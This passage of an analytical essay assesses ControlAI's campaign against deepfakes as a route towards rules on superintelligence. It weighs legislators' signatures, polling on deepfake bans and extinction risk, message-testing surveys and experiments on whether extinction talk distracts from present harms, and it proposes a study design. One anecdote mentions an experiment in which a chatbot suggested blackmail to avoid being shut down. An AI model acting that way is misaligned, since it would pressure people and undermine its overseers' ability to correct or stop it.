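The answer probably depends on the part of ControlAI's proposal. Punishing someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate places almost no burden on legitimate users of AI. Habryka's objection is much stronger against developer liability, which could end the release of open image models.

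Easier measures may also exist. WIRED reported that 50% to 80% of visitors reached the deepfake sites through search engines. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, suggested that search engines should rank such sites lower and that internet providers should block them.

Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten leading "nudifying" websites received over 10 million visits in October 2025. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since 10 September. Five of the leading sites used Cloudflare services, and six of the ten let users log in through Google.

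This supports ControlAI's view that a few large companies could do a lot to reduce abuse. But these companies supply advertising, search and web services, whereas ControlAI's report focused on suppliers of models and computing power. ControlAI's policy page also lists "service providers" among those it would hold liable, but doesn't say who they are. A law aimed at advertising and search might prevent much of the abuse at a lower cost, but it would set little precedent for regulating superintelligence.

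### What 35 MPs' signatures are worth

Another commenter was glad that ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes but doubted Alfour's evidence that the direct approach worked better. The commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The commenter looked up five of them and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, Grok and the climate impact of data centres.

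The commenter also cited a parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots, which 33 MPs had signed that month. If a motion on an ordinary AI problem attracts about as many MPs as a statement on extinction, the signatures may largely reflect a general dislike of AI. Five MPs are a very small sample, but the comparison with the motion is fair.

Alfour replied that the commenter had overlooked the briefings and two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The commenter admitted forgetting the debates but was not very impressed, saying that the Lords has little power and debates several subjects a day. The executive director of CeSIA, which does similar work in France, found the result impressive.

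One commenter raised a different objection, that information might be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but they would have to be persuaded to pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wanted a series of public commitments, each harder than the last. The Commons' failure to vote on the shutdown amendment that June suggests that the later steps are much harder.

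Some commenters also defended the work that Alfour had called avoidance. Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. ControlAI's briefings might be less convincing without such research to cite.

### Starting with a present harm

The best argument for campaigns like the one on deepfakes is that they attract people whom a campaign on extinction would not. The signatories of Critch's letter included both Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, and Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI (Brady, 2024, *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats*). Such campaigns also give an organisation practice in writing laws and a reason to meet legislators. Miotti and Wasil's team drafted legislation for both the UK and the United States.

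*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 EA Forum post by a technology founder, adds an argument from legal precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The public debate began with children and social media, but the resulting Online Safety Act imposed broad duties enforceable by a regulator, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. A deepfake law could grow in the same way, although every extension so far has concerned harm to users or victims online, which is very different from limiting superintelligence.

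The founder disagrees with Alfour less than the post's title suggests. The founder praises ControlAI for winning over parliamentarians by talking about extinction, and argues only that such talk is a poor way to mobilise the public. ControlAI's deepfake campaign relied heavily on legislators' endorsements, so the post gives the campaign only partial support.

The most obvious objection to such campaigns is that they take time. ControlAI spent about seven of its first nine months on deepfakes. Allies may also leave once they have the law they wanted, or push for rules that do nothing about extinction. People who later learn an organisation's main concern may feel used, even if everything it told them was true. None of the legislators who signed in 2024 appears to have complained of this, and many signed again.

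ControlAI has moved towards this side of the argument. Miotti now says the group keeps its message specific to superintelligence and avoids joining a general movement against technology.

Wrong predictions are another drawback. In early 2024, ControlAI warned that deepfakes were a growing threat to elections, and Miotti and Wasil expected deepfake election fraud to increase as the US vote approached. By 2026, researchers considered some of the earlier fears mistaken. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) is subtitled "We Built Detectors for a Threat That Didn't Arrive".

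When OpenAI's video generator Sora was new, a discussion on the EA Forum showed how this could damage the case about extinction risk. One user asked why convincing political deepfakes were so rare when countries such as Russia could surely make them. Many arguments about extinction assume that once enough people have a dangerous technology, someone will use it to cause a disaster. The user wondered whether, if that had not happened with deepfakes, the reasoning about extinction might be wrong too.

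Another user replied that society already had reasonable defences against fake images, which people had been making with Photoshop for years, whereas giving even a few more people access to biological weapons would be far more dangerous. Someone else suspected that bad actors were saving their deepfakes for a decisive moment. The argument about biological weapons is a good one, but a legislator who remembers only that the warning about elections was exaggerated may never hear it.

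## What surveys and experiments show about present harms and extinction risk

ControlAI told legislators that the public overwhelmingly wanted a deepfake ban. On its campaign page, it put support at 86% in the UK, 82% in Spain, 77% in France and 74% in Italy, and said that 77% of Americans favoured regulating the technology.

The European figures come from two YouGov polls that ControlAI commissioned. According to ControlAI's *Poll Results*, YouGov questioned 2,086 UK adults online in October 2023, then 1,095 people in France, 1,110 in Spain and 1,052 in Italy in late November. Opposition ranged from 5% in the UK to 12% in Italy. In its summary, ControlAI paraphrases the questions and describes the result as support for "either banning deepfakes outright, or at least severely regulating them", so some of the 86% may have wanted less than a ban. ControlAI also says on its campaign page that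 support was strong "in every country surveyed", but it gives no deepfake figure for the 1,136 Germans YouGov surveyed, who may not have been asked that question.

The campaign page gives no source for the American figure. It matches an early 2019 Pew Research Center finding that 77% of US adults wanted steps to restrict altered videos and images meant to mislead, while 22% preferred to protect the freedom to publish and see them. If this was ControlAI's source, the figure was five years old and covered all misleading edits, including those made without AI.

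Other pollsters found similar majorities. CARE's *8 in 10 Brits back ban on AI nudify tools* (2024) reports a February 2024 poll of 1,203 British adults, conducted for the Christian charity, in which 69% strongly agreed and 10% somewhat agreed with a ban on nudify websites and apps. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute polled voters in January 2024, during an uproar over fake pornography of Taylor Swift. AIPI's *Poll* found that 84% supported outlawing non-consensual deepfake pornography and 86% supported making companies restrict their models. This is good evidence that ControlAI's supply-chain approach is popular, at least for pornography, because voters were as willing to put duties on companies as on the people who make the fakes.

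### Why 86% says so little

Respondents can agree with a ban without giving anything up. CARE's question described apps that undress "women and children", and few people will tell a pollster that they want to keep such apps. Even strong agreement doesn't show whether someone would change their vote over deepfakes or write to an MP about them.

Some of the support may also be shallow. ControlAI itself said during the campaign that only 42% of Americans knew what a deepfake was. In England and Wales, Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people for the police. Science and Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that about a quarter of them agreed that making, viewing, sharing or selling these deepfakes was legally and morally acceptable, or felt neutral about it. That is far more than the 5% who opposed a ban in ControlAI's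 poll. However, opinion seems stable. The University of Maryland found that 80% of Americans wanted labels on all publicly shared deepfakes, close to the 83% it had found in 2024.

Support for a deepfake ban is also a weak guide to whether someone would back other AI rules. In the October 2023 poll, 86% supported the ban and 60% supported a treaty against smarter-than-human AI, so between 46% and 60% of respondents must have supported both. This means that between 53% and 70% of the ban's supporters backed the treaty, compared with 60% of all respondents. The difference is small because so many respondents supported the ban.

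Wording makes a large difference too. ControlAI reported majorities for every AI regulation in that poll, but 74% agreed that policy should stop AI from rapidly gaining superhuman abilities, while 60% wanted to prevent such abilities outright and 57% wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the field by the research organisation GovAI, warns that results are "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing".

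YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI again in January 2025, seven months after the deepfake campaign ended. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) put support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI at 60%, the same as before. This is weak evidence, because the wording may have changed and much else had happened, but it gives no sign that the deepfake campaign had moved the wider public. In the same poll, 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, so a policy that sounds reasonable can evidently be as popular as a deepfake ban without being about deepfakes.

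### Where extinction ranks among the public's worries

Surveys measure priorities better when they have people compare their worries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports Seismic's conclusion that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

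The gap looks smaller in the survey figures than in that ranking. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. It also reports, citing Seismic's survey among others, that around 60% of people worry about losing control of AI, though people can have that worry without expecting human extinction.

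Respondents also considered AI as a whole a minor problem, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A commenter on an EA Forum post about the results, *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, noted that AI came last among the problems listed.

The ranking supports starting with a present harm, because it is evidence that the public will pay attention to jobs or children sooner than to extinction. It isn't direct evidence for starting with deepfakes, which are missing from Seismic's main themes. AI itself also ranks low, which weakens the case slightly, because a campaign on any AI issue has to compete with war and unemployment.

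People who favour talking about extinction directly, as Alfour does, could explain a low ranking by saying that few people have heard the argument. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tracks public awareness, asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* takes its figure from a survey of 300 people. Its author calls the method rough but is confident that awareness is rising, and thinks majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely. ControlAI's figure of 60% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI may mean that British opinion is different, or that many people want such a ban for reasons other than extinction.

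### Which messages people find compelling

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Seismic also tested 18 messages directly on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

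Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is the best available evidence that extinction is a poor opening message for the general public, but it has limits. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the last-placed theme might still persuade many people. Each theme had just three messages, so a single bad one can pull down the average. Trippenbach and colleagues say this happened to mental health because of a line about an AI therapist. Choosing a message as compelling is also very different from acting on it. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action.

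Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by mortality avoidance, the tendency to push away reminders of death. That doesn't fit their own data very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, and focus groups on the children theme kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide. Another of their explanations, that people engage most with things close to their own lives, seems more plausible but is incomplete. *Study Report*, written by Travis M. and published by Clearer Thinking, found that in October 2025 Americans worried more about AI's effects on society than on themselves.

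One anecdote points the other way. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, it reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Videos sponsored by ControlAI have also done well, including an episode of the science channel SciShow with 1.8 million views. Views measure curiosity, though. The show's host, Hank Green, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

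### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how concern about extinction relates to concern about present harms. The experiments tested a common criticism of the extinction argument, that it distracts people from the harm AI already does.

Three online experiments included 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. The dates happened to fall in the middle and at the end of ControlAI's campaign. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on a different topic for each group: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten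 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

In Study 1, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause each kind of outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and significance, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

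The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could have produced a result, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
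| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 supports the distraction complaint, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The Study 3 figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so any real fall was probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

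*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, calls the finding "rather definitive" and also claims that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. The table doesn't support the second claim, because the increase remained significant after the correction only in Study 1.

Participants in every group considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones, but thought the impact would be about as large. People may therefore put extinction last in Seismic's ranking mainly because they doubt it will happen.

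These experiments measured individual opinions, but a campaign can take money, staff and legislators' time away from other issues without changing anyone's opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open the effects on funding and on what institutions pay attention to. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom the LessWrong post quotes, makes a similar distinction between individual opinion and advocacy coalitions. He now thinks he was wrong to worry about distraction at either level, and says the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other.

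### The experiment that is missing

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether hearing about extinction weakens concern about present harms. ControlAI spent seven months telling people about a present harm, and the effect need not be the same in that direction, as a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out. Concern about present harms was already high and may be hard to reduce. Belief in extinction risk is weaker, so a message about deepfakes might raise it by making AI seem dangerous, or lower it by making the danger seem manageable.

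Hoes and Gilardi's public data may already contain part of the answer. One of their groups read only headlines about immediate risks, and everyone in Study 3 also rated existential risks. A chart in their article plots those ratings, but the text gives no estimate of how the immediate-risk headlines changed them. Study 2 also measured support for AI governance. Anyone could compare the immediate-risk group with the group that read nothing, though the result would concern present harms in general, not deepfakes in particular.

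No published experiment appears to test whether a message about deepfakes changes support for rules on superintelligence. Seismic's test did not include a deepfake theme or measure support for policies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a helpful before-and-after design, in which 815 Americans read one of five briefing packets. One was a "Doomsday" packet, but the other four differed in how they described language models and recommendation systems.

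A direct test would randomly assign people to read a deepfake message, an extinction message, both, or neither. Researchers would then ask whether they support specific policies, such as a deepfake ban, liability for developers, customer checks by compute providers, a cap on training compute and a ban on superintelligence. They would ask again several weeks later, since a change that fades within days is of little use to a campaign.

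Comparing the group that read only the deepfake message with the group that read nothing would show whether concern about deepfakes spreads to superintelligence without any further argument. Comparing the group that read both messages with the group that read only the extinction message would test the wedge idea more directly, because it would show whether people are more receptive to the extinction argument after reading about deepfakes. The deepfake message should therefore come first, ideally by a few weeks for some participants.

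If 60% of the group that read nothing supported a ban on superintelligence, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group, or 5,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. If a quarter dropped out before the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 7,800. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more.

The same study could test the worry about trust. At the second survey, the researchers could tell a random half of those who had read the deepfake message that its sender's main concern was extinction, then ask everyone how much they trusted the sender. They could also offer participants a chance to email their MP, which would measure commitment better than a survey answer. To learn about legislators, who might react differently from the public, ControlAI could randomise whether its briefings open with deepfakes or with extinction.
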